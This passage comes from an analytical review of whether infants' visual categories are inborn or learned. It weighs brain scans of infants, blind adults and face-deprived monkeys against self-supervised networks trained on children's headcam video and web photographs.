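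Pandey and colleagues tested whether a chick needs considerable inborn knowledge of objects to recognise one from new angles after seeing so little. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a simulated agent around each one, and recorded 10,000 images from its point of view. They then trained networks on those images with five self-supervised methods. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. The networks that treated views close together in time as related also succeeded and failed at similar angles to the chicks.

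So a week with one object may provide enough information for a general-purpose learner. The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because the researchers tested them with a linear probe trained on labeled views of the test objects, whereas the chicks received no labels. The agent also covered the range of views a chick could have had, rather than the views any particular chick had.

Other experiments show that inborn abilities aren't enough. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a solid-looking object learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object didn't. If chicks hatched with a full system for representing shapes, they should have been able to learn from the drawing too. Neither experiment tests categories directly, since recognising one object from a new angle is easier than grouping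 several different cats.

### Category regions in people born blind

In sighted adults, the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, contains patches that respond most strongly to particular categories, such as faces, bodies or places. Each patch is in roughly the same position in everyone. If the brain learns these categories through vision, people who have never seen anything shouldn't have the patches.

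People blind from birth seem to have category selectivity similar to that of sighted people. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) describes an experiment in which 14 people blind from birth listened to natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and concludes that visual experience is not the origin of category selectivity in this part of the brain. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, used sounds from eight categories and found that the similarities among brain responses partly matched those that pictures produce in sighted people. The match was closer in blind listeners than in sighted ones. MIT News reports that the region specialised for faces also becomes active when people born blind touch a three-dimensional model of a face.

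There is similar evidence for animacy. In sighted people, animals and artefacts produce stronger responses on different sides of the ventral cortex. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes work by Mahon and colleagues that found the same arrangement in people born blind, but notes that several researchers doubt how specific it is. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people's brains respond selectively to living things.

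These results show that the brain can develop such regions without vision, but not that it can do so without experience. The participants were adults who had spent decades hearing dogs, touching faces and talking about both. They had also learned the names of the categories, so they had received much of the teaching that this comparison is meant to exclude.

It is also unclear how far the regions keep their usual role. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing* proposed that, in blind people, the brain area where the face region normally lies responds to language, and tested this by playing speech to 12 people born blind. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* likewise attributes the separation partly to vision. Nancy Kanwisher, who led the experiment with the model faces, told MIT News that visual input probably does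 play a role in sighted people.

Infants seem to be born with wiring that carries certain kinds of information to certain parts of the brain, which is much less than being born with a category of faces. For instance, a region wired to areas that deal with social life might come to handle faces in a sighted person and something else about people in a blind one.

### Brain scans at two months

O'Doherty and colleagues looked for categories in sighted infants. They scanned 130 infants about two months after their due date and obtained usable data from 101. They also had usable data from 44 infants at nine months, mostly the same children, and from 17 adults.

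Each infant lay awake in the scanner and watched pictures on the ceiling above its face while nursery rhymes played through headphones. Each picture appeared for three seconds and doubled in size, as if approaching, to hold the infant's attention. There were three pictures each of cats, birds, crabs, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, food, towels, fences, trees, supermarket shelves and shopping carts. The researchers left out human faces because earlier studies had found responses to them.

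The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, here 3 millimetres across, and estimates the activity in each. The researchers correlated one infant's pattern of activity for one picture with another infant's pattern for the same or a different picture. They averaged the results over 14,108 pairs of scanning runs from different infants to produce one table of similarities for each age group. They then compared these tables with the ones they would expect from various categories.

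| Correlation | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy, after perceptual controls (ventral cortex) | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large or small inanimate things, after controls (ventral cortex) | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
| Match to adults, early visual cortex | 0.788 | 0.792 | – |
| Match to adults, ventral cortex | 0.577 | 0.654 | – |
| Match to adults, lateral cortex | 0.120 | 0.298 | – |

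The main result, in the first row, is that the two-month-olds' ventral cortex still reflected the animacy distinction after the researchers controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the pictured things. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.164 to 0.233), but it is weak. Animacy accounts for roughly 4% of the remaining pattern at two months, 30% at nine months and 43% in adults, estimated by squaring the correlations. The infants' basic-level categories also remained after the same controls, to a similar degree.

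The results were very different in lateral visual cortex, on the outer side of the brain, which in adults responds to the shapes of objects and shows clear categories. In two-month-olds it showed no categories, and the average pattern from half of the infants had a correlation of only 0.032 with the average from the other half. The scanner's signal was about as good there as in early visual cortex, so the researchers conclude that this region in the infants had no consistent response to the differences between pictures.

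This doesn't fit well with the idea that vision develops in order, with simple features first and categories last. Lateral cortex comes before the ventral regions in the usual sequence of visual processing, but categories appeared first in the ventral regions. In The Transmitter, senior researcher Rhodri Cusack suggests that the lateral regions may develop categories only once infants can reach for and grasp things. O'Doherty adds that individual infants may have structure there that the group analysis didn't test for.

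Words are unlikely to explain the early categories. *Deep Neural Network Models of Infant Visual Cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, compared the brain data with similarities between the category names in a model trained on text. It found no correspondence at two months, but some by nine months, when infants understand a few nouns.

### What the match with networks implies

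O'Doherty and colleagues put the same 36 pictures through three versions of AlexNet, an image network from 2012: one with random connection weights, one trained on labeled photographs, and Konkle and Alvarez's self-supervised model.

The researchers expected an incompletely trained network to match infants best, because a trained network has seen tens of thousands of times more images than an infant has. Instead, the fully trained network matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. Untrained networks matched infants' early visual cortex better than adults', which suggests that the infants' visual system was less developed. In all age groups, the ventral cortex was most similar to the network's deep layers, which respond to complex combinations of features. For infants, the results were much the same whether the network was trained with or without labels.

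This is progress by the conditions set out at the start, because the match doesn't depend on category labels and exceeds an untrained baseline, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. An ordinary network can therefore acquire features like those in an infant's brain by learning from photographs.

If a model learns human categories from images without labels, that doesn't show that infants acquired them the same way. Some cells in the retina, for example, compare the light at one point with the light around it, which is an efficient way to detect edges in natural scenes. O'Doherty and colleagues treat this as an adaptation to the statistics of the visual world. A program could learn a similar filter from photographs, but that wouldn't mean each baby has to learn it. Evolution and learning can both produce a system that suits the images an animal will meet, so comparing the finished systems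 can't establish which was responsible.

The researchers leave the question open. They point out that two-month-olds see detail and colour poorly, which makes it doubtful that experience alone produced such distinct categories. They propose that infants may be born with a tendency to respond to categories in general and enough flexibility to learn the particular things around them. On that view, infants refine a structure that was already there during the seven months between the scans.

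### How strong is the evidence?

In the ventral cortex of two-month-olds, the average raw correlations between pictures were tiny, from about −0.008 to 0.008, compared with −0.046 to 0.068 in adults. One infant's response to a cat is therefore almost no help in predicting another infant's response to a cat. The pattern appears only after averaging thousands of comparisons, but it is consistent. Averages from separate halves of the sample had a correlation of 0.74, after an adjustment for the smaller number of infants in each half.

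Averaging also means the result describes a group rather than any one infant. Among the 38 infants with enough good data at both ages, a two-month-old's pattern was no more like its own pattern at nine months than like another infant's. The researchers attribute this to noise in individual scans, which is plausible. But the study can't show that a particular two-month-old has a category of cats.

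The method compares different infants' brains cube by cube, so it detects a category only if pictures from that category activate the same places in different infants. If all infants learned the same categories but their brains laid them out differently, the method would find nothing. A positive result therefore suggests that something common to all infants, such as inborn wiring, determines the layout. The categories themselves could still be learned, because a shared layout could determine where each infant stores what it learns.

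The perceptual controls are another weak point, because four simple measures can't capture every visual difference between a squirrel and a supermarket shelf. Animals have eyes, fur and curved outlines, whereas fences, shelves and shopping carts have repeating straight lines. A brain that sorted pictures by curvature would separate many of the animals from many of the other things without having a category for animals.

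The rubber duck fits this explanation well, since it has eyes, a beak and a rounded body but is not alive. O'Doherty and colleagues classed it as animate when they mapped the brain responses, because it grouped with the animals at every age. That decision makes the map look tidier than an independent definition of animacy would. If they used the same label to calculate the scores, it would affect those too. Of the 630 pairs of different pictures, 99 pair a rubber duck with something else, and reclassifying the ducks as inanimate reverses the prediction for all 99.

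The category tests also compared each picture with itself across infants. A picture always matches itself on animacy, so these comparisons raise the score a little. The researchers report that leaving them out lowered the correlations slightly but did not change the overall pattern.

Finally, the researchers used the adults' own scans to choose pictures that fitted known principles of organisation in adult brains, so the adults are not an independent comparison. This probably inflates the adults' score for animacy, and some of the apparent growth between nine months and adulthood may therefore come from the choice of pictures. None of this explains away the two-month-olds' result, but that result shows only that their brains register visual differences that correlate with animacy, not that they have a category of living things.

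### Why EEG finds categories later

An EEG study of 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months, *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, gives a different timetable. The infants watched grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars, shown at just over four per second. In one condition, every fifth picture was a face. Brain activity should then have a rhythm at the rate of the pictures, plus a second rhythm that repeats once every five pictures if the brain treats faces differently from the rest.

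The 17 infants aged three to four months responded strongly to the pictures but showed no reliable response to any category, except a weak one to cars. A response to faces appeared at four to six months, and responses to limbs, corridors and characters at six to eight months.

The researchers also tried to decode what each infant was looking at by comparing the infant's brain activity with the average for each category in other infants of the same age. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Decoding worked reliably only from six months, and mostly because of faces. At six to eight months, it succeeded for faces in 93% of infants, but for the other categories in fewer than 40%.

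The researchers think this order reflects experience. Cameras worn by infants show that faces make up about a quarter of what they see in the first three months, while hands make up less than a tenth and become more common later. That fits with faces coming first and limbs second. But they acknowledge that brain regions might instead mature in an order unrelated to what infants see.

Evidence of categories at two months is hard to reconcile with evidence of almost none at three to four months, but the pictures probably explain some of the difference. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, note that the earlier EEG study used small, grey faces on scrambled backgrounds, which are hard for an infant with blurry vision to see. They tested 46 infants aged about two to six months with two sets of colour photographs, one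 with larger, brighter items and smoother backgrounds.

The younger half, who were 100 days old on average, showed no response to faces in the standard photographs. With the clearer photographs, they showed a response at nine of the 17 electrodes over the back of the head. The same infants saw both sets, so they already had an ability that the standard photographs didn't reveal. However, Rekow and colleagues didn't test infants with scrambled versions of the clearer photographs, so simple visual differences may account for part of the response.

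The age at which one of these studies detects a category is therefore only the latest age at which it could have appeared. O'Doherty and colleagues made detection easier by showing coloured objects without backgrounds, for three seconds each, to many more infants. They also combined weak signals from the whole group, whereas some of the EEG analyses looked for consistent categories within individual infants.

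Brain scans of older infants also show that categories appear early. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, showed videos to 32 infants aged two to nine months. All three brain regions that specialise in scenes in adults already responded more to scenes than to objects, faces and other comparison videos. This was true even of infants who couldn't yet crawl, so the response doesn't require moving around on one's own. The effect didn't reliably grow with age, although the data were noisy.

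Kamps and colleagues surveyed 222 parents to estimate how much infants see while being carried or pushed around. The younger half of the scanned infants, aged 3.7 months on average, would have spent about 147 hours moving forwards through scenes, which may be enough to learn from. The results are equally consistent with brain regions that need almost no visual experience. They therefore limit how long any learning could have taken, but don't show that learning took place.

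### Why would the brain be ahead of behaviour?

O'Doherty and colleagues found an animacy distinction at two months, but they say looking behaviour doesn't reflect it until 10 months. The gap is probably smaller, because in Spriet and colleagues' second experiment, four-month-olds' looking followed animacy once all the pictures were the same size.

A difference in sensitivity between the two methods could explain the remaining gap. The correlation of 0.198 came from thousands of comparisons between 101 brains, whereas a looking experiment usually tests a few dozen infants, who get distracted. A weak category would also have little effect on where they look.

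Infants may have category information in visual cortex that they don't yet use. A difference in visual cortex has to reach the systems that control attention before it can affect looking, and in young infants those systems respond mostly to size and other conspicuous features. Similarly, a linear probe can find a category in a network even if the network doesn't use it. O'Doherty told The Transmitter that the infants can distinguish a cat, "but do they know what that is, what it means?" The scans can't answer that. It would be better evidence of such knowledge if an infant expected a new animal to move by itself.

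Newborn monkeys prefer to look at face-like patterns, but Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, found that the face regions in macaques' brains emerge over the first year. The preference therefore seems to come first. It may depend on a simple inborn detector, which the cortex later supplements with a category learned from experience. If so, a newborn's preference for faces is different from an adult's category of faces, and finding the preference is weak evidence that the category is inborn.

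### Evidence that could decide between them

The strongest evidence for learning comes from monkeys raised without seeing faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes an experiment in which caretakers wore masks and room dividers hid the other monkeys for the first year. The monkeys could still see hands and bodies. Later scans showed no face regions, but regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places. The monkeys also preferred to look at hands, whereas normally raised monkeys preferred faces. Seeing faces later never produced face regions as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

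Arcaro and Livingstone argue that primates are born with maps rather than categories. In these maps, neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the brain, and this arrangement repeats across visual cortex. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* reports such maps in newborn macaques, whose face regions don't appear until about 200 days. The parts of the map for central vision respond more to small, curved shapes, and the parts for peripheral vision respond more to long, straight ones. Since monkeys look directly at faces, the faces they see always activate the parts for central vision.

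This explains the regular layout without inborn categories, and also accounts for categories that evolution could not have prepared the brain for. Monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed regions for them in consistent locations, and people who had played a lot of Pokémon as children developed regions for its characters. Those categories came with training or names, so these findings show that experience can add category regions to the brain, but not which categories a learner finds unprompted.

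Raising monkeys with masked caretakers reveals less about animacy than about faces, because the monkeys still saw bodies and moving people and could learn about animals from them. Other systems may also react differently to the loss of one category. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet on photographs from which they had removed every face, and units that preferred faces still developed, although they were less specialised. A network can therefore respond selectively to a category it has never seen, by using features it learned from other things. If a newborn did the same, the category might appear to be inborn.

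The most direct test would be to scan infants in their first few days while they view O'Doherty and colleagues' 36 pictures. If visual experience creates the categories, newborns' brain responses should differ with simple visual features but, with good controls, not with animacy. If evolution supplies the categories, the responses should already differ with animacy. Newborns' blurry vision would make a negative result hard to interpret, so researchers would need large, high-contrast pictures and evidence that the newborns could tell them apart.

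People born with cataracts offer another test, because surgery gives them sight at a known date. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, studied people who were blind for a short period after birth. Their early visual cortex showed impaired responses to simple visual properties, but their responses to categories did not show the same impairment. This suggests that categories don't depend on seeing normally in the first months, but these people had also been able to see for a long time since their operations. Scanning people within days of surgery, and again some months later, would separate the responses that were present before surgery from those that developed with sight.

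O'Doherty and colleagues may already have the data for a useful comparison between babies born early and those born on time, which they plan to make. They scheduled scans by due date, and 29 of the 130 two-month-olds they scanned had been born early. A baby born eight weeks early would have had about four months of visual experience by its scan, compared with two for a baby born on its due date, though their brains would be about the same age since conception. The early babies should be ahead if experience builds the categories, but the extra two months should make little difference if the brain develops them on its own schedule. Premature birth can affect the brain in other ways, so finding no advantage would be ambiguous, but a clear advantage for the early babies would be hard to explain without learning.

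## What can be learned from a child's own view

An infant and a network trained on web photographs differ both in how they learn and in what they have seen. Researchers can remove much of the second difference by training a network on video from a small camera worn on a child's head. These headcam models are the closest link between the infant and model studies. If a general-purpose network learns human categories from the video, a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn them without inborn knowledge of animals or objects. Evolution could still have supplied the categories, but it would be harder to argue that infants see too little to learn them and so must be born with them.

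### What the cameras record

Most of this research uses *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), a set of recordings available to other researchers. Three children wore a camera on a headband for about two hours a week: Sam from 6 to 30 months of age, Alice from 8 to 31 and Asa from 7 to 24. A fisheye lens widened the view to 109 by 70 degrees. The recordings total about 500 hours of ordinary life, mostly in and around the children's homes.

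BabyView is a newer collection and, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), the largest of its kind. Its camera has a taller field of view and better sound (*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, 2025), as well as motion sensors (*BabyVLM-V2*, 2025). *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to five years.

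Headcam videos look very different from web photographs, which usually show one thing in the middle of the picture. In the videos, things are often blurred, half hidden or at the edge of the frame, and the same few rooms appear week after week. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so a million of them contain much less variety than a million photographs.

Nobody assembled the videos around named categories, so the main objection to ImageNet does not apply to them. But the child chose where to look, so any inborn preference for faces or animals can affect the training data through the child's head movements.

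### Categories from images alone

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on each child's video, without the sound. They cut the video into 288-second episodes, so that 200 hours made 2,500 episodes, and trained each network to identify which episode a frame came from. Within an episode, the light and viewing angle change many times, while the room and the main things in it mostly stay the same. A network that relies on what stays the same will therefore identify the episode more accurately.

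The researchers then trained a linear probe to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 20.9% with the network trained on Sam's video, about 18% with the networks trained on the other two children's videos, and 1.2% with an untrained network. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture a probe for "cat" relied on, the region usually extended beyond the cat. The network may have learned partly where cats tend to be, since the training task rewards it for recognising the room.

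In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) repeated the experiment with larger networks and DINO, a method that trains a network to represent differently cropped and recoloured copies of a frame similarly. They averaged the results of nine tests, eight of which used linear probes trained with labels. The scores below are percentages of what the same network achieved after training on all of ImageNet.

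| Training images | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short web videos of people doing things, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Sam, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Alice, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Headcam video from adults, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Asa, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

69.7 overstates what the network learned from Sam's video because it doesn't subtract the untrained score. Training on his video raised the score by 51 points and training on all of ImageNet raised it by 81, so his video produced about 63% of the improvement that ImageNet did.

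The scores for the three children's videos are close together, although the children lived in different homes. Video from adults' headcams gave a similar result, so the result doesn't depend on a child's particular way of looking. These findings help to meet the condition that categories should recur across different learners, but only for learners trained on different data, because the networks in the table all have the same architecture and training method.

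Changing the training method makes a bigger difference. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) used linear probes for 26 categories from Sam's surroundings to compare several networks trained on his video. DINO networks scored about 73%, while networks trained to fill in hidden parts of the video scored 45% to 59%. As Kulveit would expect, what a probe can find depends on the network's training method as well as its data.

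Tests on a child's own video can also be too easy. Sam's family had two cats, so a probe could do well on "cat" by recognising those two animals. ImageNet photographs avoid this problem. Orhan and colleagues also trained probes on 27 toys from each of 12 categories and tested them on three other toys from each, and the headcam networks still did reasonably well.

All these scores measure what a person with labels can read out of the networks. To test for grouping without labels, Orhan and Lake took a few photographs and looked up the ten others that the network placed nearest to each. The photographs near an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals. Those near a thatched roof included hay rolls, which have a similar texture. In an untrained network, the neighbours mainly shared a colour. The trained network's neighbours are the best sign that a headcam network groups things by kind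 without labels, though the elephant example suggests a broad category like mammal more than a basic-level one. The evidence is limited to a handful of examples, without a score.

Orhan and Lake also mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing mostly occupied separate areas. They present this as structure that the network learned without labeled examples. The training used no labels, but drawing the map required them, because Orhan and Lake first averaged all the pictures in each category. Averaging hides any pictures that the network placed among the wrong things. The map therefore shows that the network puts the average labrador near the average poodle, which is evidence for a "dog" category only if someone has already sorted the pictures by breed.

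### Adding what the child hears

Vong and colleagues added speech in 2024 with a model called CVCL. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) reports that the model used about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from 61 hours of Sam's video. The image network first learned from Sam's video alone. The researchers then froze all of it except a final linear layer, and used contrastive learning to train that layer and a word network to match each frame with the words spoken at the time.

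To test the model, researchers give it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, one of which shows a ball. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested CVCL on pictures from Sam's video, and it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

CVCL learns in the order that Wentworth and Lorell propose for children: it first sorts what it sees, then attaches names. Its success shows that the network had learned features from images alone that names could be attached to. But the final layer works much like a linear probe whose labels come from adults' speech, so this success doesn't show that balls, for example, already formed a cluster. The model also went through the 37,500 utterances up to 400 times, which is far more exposure than the few examples per word in Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

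Vong and Lake have since repeated the experiment with all three children, using about 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances. Each child's recordings were enough for a model to learn which words go with which things, so the 2024 result wasn't peculiar to Sam. The models could also apply the words to the other children's videos and, to some extent, to photographs of objects on white backgrounds.

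A child, however, lives through each day only once and in order. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a model called BabyCL on Sam's recordings chronologically. The model divides the video into events of about three minutes and learns to match altered copies of a frame, to identify which event a frame came from, and to match frames with speech. While it trains on new footage, it also trains on stored frames and utterances from earlier.

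BabyCL scored 43.4% on the four-picture test. CVCL scored only 27.5%, barely better than guessing, when it went through the recordings once with no stored examples. Memory therefore seems to matter a great deal. BabyCL has a large memory by default, storing up to 60% of the video, and its score fell to 38.5% when it could store only 12%. The researchers also trained linear probes on 24 categories from Sam's video, but they didn't look for clusters. The probes reached 45.7% for BabyCL and 60.2% for CVCL with its usual repeated training.

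### The same cup again and again

When a cup appears in an infant's recordings, it is usually the same cup. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, describe an earlier diary study of a one-year-old whose experience of ducks came mainly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To find out whether this was typical, they studied headcam images from 87 meals eaten by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. People identified every individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window.

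On average, the most common object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of a category, and the three most common accounted for 78%. For tables, the most common one accounted for 75%. An infant therefore sees few different cups but sees one of them from many angles, in different light and in different places.

This could make it harder to learn a category that includes other people's cups. To test this, Ramirez and colleagues trained networks on small sets of images from six categories. In some sets, one object per category appeared in far more images than the others did, while in other sets all the objects appeared equally often. The networks were slightly better at classifying objects they had never seen after training on the uneven sets. This was true for every network and both types of image that the researchers tried.

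The researchers suggest that seeing one cup many times teaches a learner how a cup's appearance can change, which then helps it recognise a new one. This is plausible, but their networks were trained with category labels, on animal faces and computer-drawn objects rather than the infants' own images. The experiment shows that repeated views needn't stop a network from generalising a category when it has labels. It doesn't show whether a learner without labels would group the family's cup with a stranger's or with the kitchen table.

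### Finding objects before kinds

A learner must be able to separate a cup from the table under it before it can group cups. Aw and colleagues train their network, which they call a zero-shot world model, on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network receives all of the first frame and a tenth of the second, and learns to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second are useful mainly for showing how things have moved.

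Once the network is trained, the researchers find an object by pretending to move part of it. For example, they shift a small patch of a cup and see what else the network predicts will move. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the cup. Wentworth and Lorell's sketch of how a mind might form the idea of a teacup also relies on the parts of a cup moving together.

"Zero-shot" means the researchers get these answers without labels or trained probes. The network trained on BabyView outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on outlines drawn by people. Given two views of a scene, it also identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child did about as well on most tests, even when it went through them only once, in order of the child's age.

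The network depends on some human design. People worked out which patches to move and what to compare, and results were substantially worse when the researchers hid equal amounts of both frames. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given infants circuits that do something similar. On that view, infants would be born with a method of finding objects but would have to learn how things move.

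This is good evidence that a child's view contains enough information to find objects, but Aw and colleagues say their model doesn't address how named categories arise. It can find the edges of a cat without grouping it with other cats. A useful next step would be to sort the objects by how they move, since Mandler thinks infants' earliest concept of an animal is something that starts moving by itself.

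Finding objects doesn't require a child's view either. In *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a 65-minute walking tour of Zurich, using depth estimates from another network. They report an 8.0% improvement on a standard measure of finding objects without labels. They didn't test whether the objects formed categories without labels.

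Better object-finding may not improve category learning by much. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model like CVCL that also tracks objects from frame to frame. Tracking raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on a four-picture test with 15 categories.

### A child's view and the infant brain

In *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025) compared the similarities in their brain scans of two-month-olds and adults with those inside two models, CVCL and CLIP. CLIP learned by matching 400 million web images with their captions.

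CVCL matched the two-month-olds' ventral visual cortex significantly better than CLIP did, but the reverse was true in adults. In a search of visual cortex one small area at a time, only CVCL reliably matched any areas of the infants' ventral cortex, while both models did so in adults.

CVCL's features may be more like an infant's than CLIP's are because CVCL learned from a child's view, or because CLIP had almost 700 times as many training images. Orhan and Lake found that networks trained on less varied data tend to be more sensitive to backgrounds and simple features such as contours. Two-month-olds have blurry vision, so their brains might resemble any network with simple features. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a third model on 600,000 web images with captions. If it matched infants as well as CVCL does, the child's view would not be the reason for the match.

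Both models were also trained with language, while two-month-olds understand no words. CVCL learned most of its visual features before it received any speech, but the researchers measured its output layer, which is the part that speech changes. The presence of language alone therefore can't explain why one model fits infants better, although captions are very different from speech to a toddler. We also learn little from this comparison about whether a model without language would show the same advantage, but Konkle and Alvarez's model, which was trained without text, did match infants' brains in the later study.

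### What the recordings leave out

Headcam models still learn much less from each image than models trained on photographs. Sam's 194 hours of video provide about 3.5 million frames at the five frames per second that Orhan and Lake used. Their network reached the same average score when trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs. This is partly because the photographs are more varied, and perhaps partly because several of the nine tests used ImageNet pictures.

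Orhan and Lake note that the three children's recordings add up to only about 40 days of waking life, and that a more realistic amount would be roughly a hundred times larger. That difference could explain why the models fall short of a two-year-old, but it explains less about how they compare with a two-month-old. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has about 480 waking hours in its first two months, almost exactly the amount of video Orhan and Lake used.

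Age is the more serious problem for that comparison. SAYCam starts at six months and BabyView at about five, so neither shows what infants see before their brains can distinguish animals from other things. By six months, infants can reach for things and are starting to understand a few words. But the mealtime recordings come from a larger collection that begins at three weeks. Researchers could train a network only on video from the first two months, blurred to match a young infant's eyesight, and test whether it separates the animals from the other things in O'Doherty and colleagues' 36 pictures. If it did, and an untrained network didn't, two months of looking would be enough in principle to learn the distinction.

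The models also learn only by watching. A child can pick up a cup, turn it over and feel its shape, whereas a network receives only what the camera recorded. The child's choices shape that recording, and the network benefits from them but makes none of its own. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) examines one such choice, where to look, using headcam and eye-tracking data from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. It compares video cropped around the places where the toddlers looked with video cropped at random places, and concludes that the toddlers' gaze helps a network learn about objects. If so, results from training on the whole frame may underestimate what a child can learn.

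A single lens also misses the depth information that two eyes provide. Aw and colleagues' network could judge depth from two views after learning from ordinary video, so this loss may not matter much for finding objects. Touch and action may be harder to replace. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes tests of whether video models trained on SAYCam predict physically possible events better than impossible ones, and argues that vision alone may not be enough. Action could matter for categories too, especially for objects that people group by use, such as chairs.

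## Do vision models trained without labels recover the human hierarchy?

A model trained on millions of varied web photographs is more likely to recover human categories than one trained on a few hundred hours of headcam video. But people took, posted and selected those photographs, so if the model succeeds, it is harder to rule out that their choices helped.

In 2012, researchers at Google trained a network on unlabeled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded strongly to cats. They identified it by testing the units on labeled pictures, and one unit doesn't show how the network arranged everything else.

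DINO followed in 2021. A linear probe on its representations reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). The network's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture it draws on, looked much like outlines of the objects, although it was trained without any outlines.

Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) looked at several levels of category at once in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*. They mostly used CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories belong to 20 broader groups. The fish group, for example, contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. One part of their network's loss pulled together the representations of altered copies of a picture, and another kept all representations from becoming the same.

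To measure grouping, the researchers averaged the representations of the training pictures in each category, then checked how often a picture lay closest to its own category's average. After training, about 41% of pictures did, compared with 1% for guessing. The network learned to match altered copies early on, but its grouping by category kept improving long afterwards. Most of the later improvement came from the part of the loss that keeps representations apart. The researchers don't know why that part of the loss should favour human categories.

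The researchers also checked whether the network favoured human categories over arbitrary ones. They took a second network, trained with labels, and used its answers at different stages of training as categories. Before training, it sorted pictures consistently but arbitrarily, and by the end it sorted them much as people do. The self-supervised network's representations fitted the human-like sortings better than the arbitrary ones, and this advantage grew as it trained. They didn't compare human categories with other sensible ways to sort the pictures, such as by background.

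Linear probes improved during training for both the 100 categories and the 20 groups. They were generally better in deeper layers, where the broader groups gained relatively more. But a probe that can pick out sharks, rays and trout can mostly pick out fish too, so its success doesn't show that the network places all fish together.

### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) asked whether a network would develop units like the adult brain's regions for faces, bodies, scenes and written words if nothing in its training favoured these categories. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels, then showed it the pictures neuroscientists use to locate such regions in people. They picked out the units that responded reliably more to one category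 than to the others.

In one late layer of the trained network, 35.7% of the units preferred one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained units' preferences were about half as strong and, unlike the trained units', didn't carry over to a second set of pictures. Someone who only counted units would therefore have wrongly concluded that the untrained network had some of these categories too.

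The researchers also trained a linear readout to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then switched off one type of unit at a time, such as all the face units or all the scene units, and measured how much accuracy each category lost. The losses from removing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation across all pairs of unit types was 0.02. Removing different types of unit therefore did not tend to reduce accuracy on the same categories, whereas it should have if every unit contributed to every category.

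This is good evidence that a general training task can produce specialised units, so finding specialised regions in a brain doesn't show that they evolved for those categories. It is weaker evidence that the network divides the world as people do. The researchers looked only for categories already known from human brains, so their method would have missed a unit for a grouping nobody has thought of. Prince and colleagues also stress that the units depend on which pictures the network is trained on. A network trained only on faces, for example, would learn features for telling faces apart.

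### Sorting photographs into clusters

Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, report some of the best results from clustering without labels. They start with DINOv2 representations and find each picture's close neighbours. They then train 50 small classifiers to put each picture in the same cluster as its neighbours, combine the results into one clustering, and train a final classifier to reproduce it.

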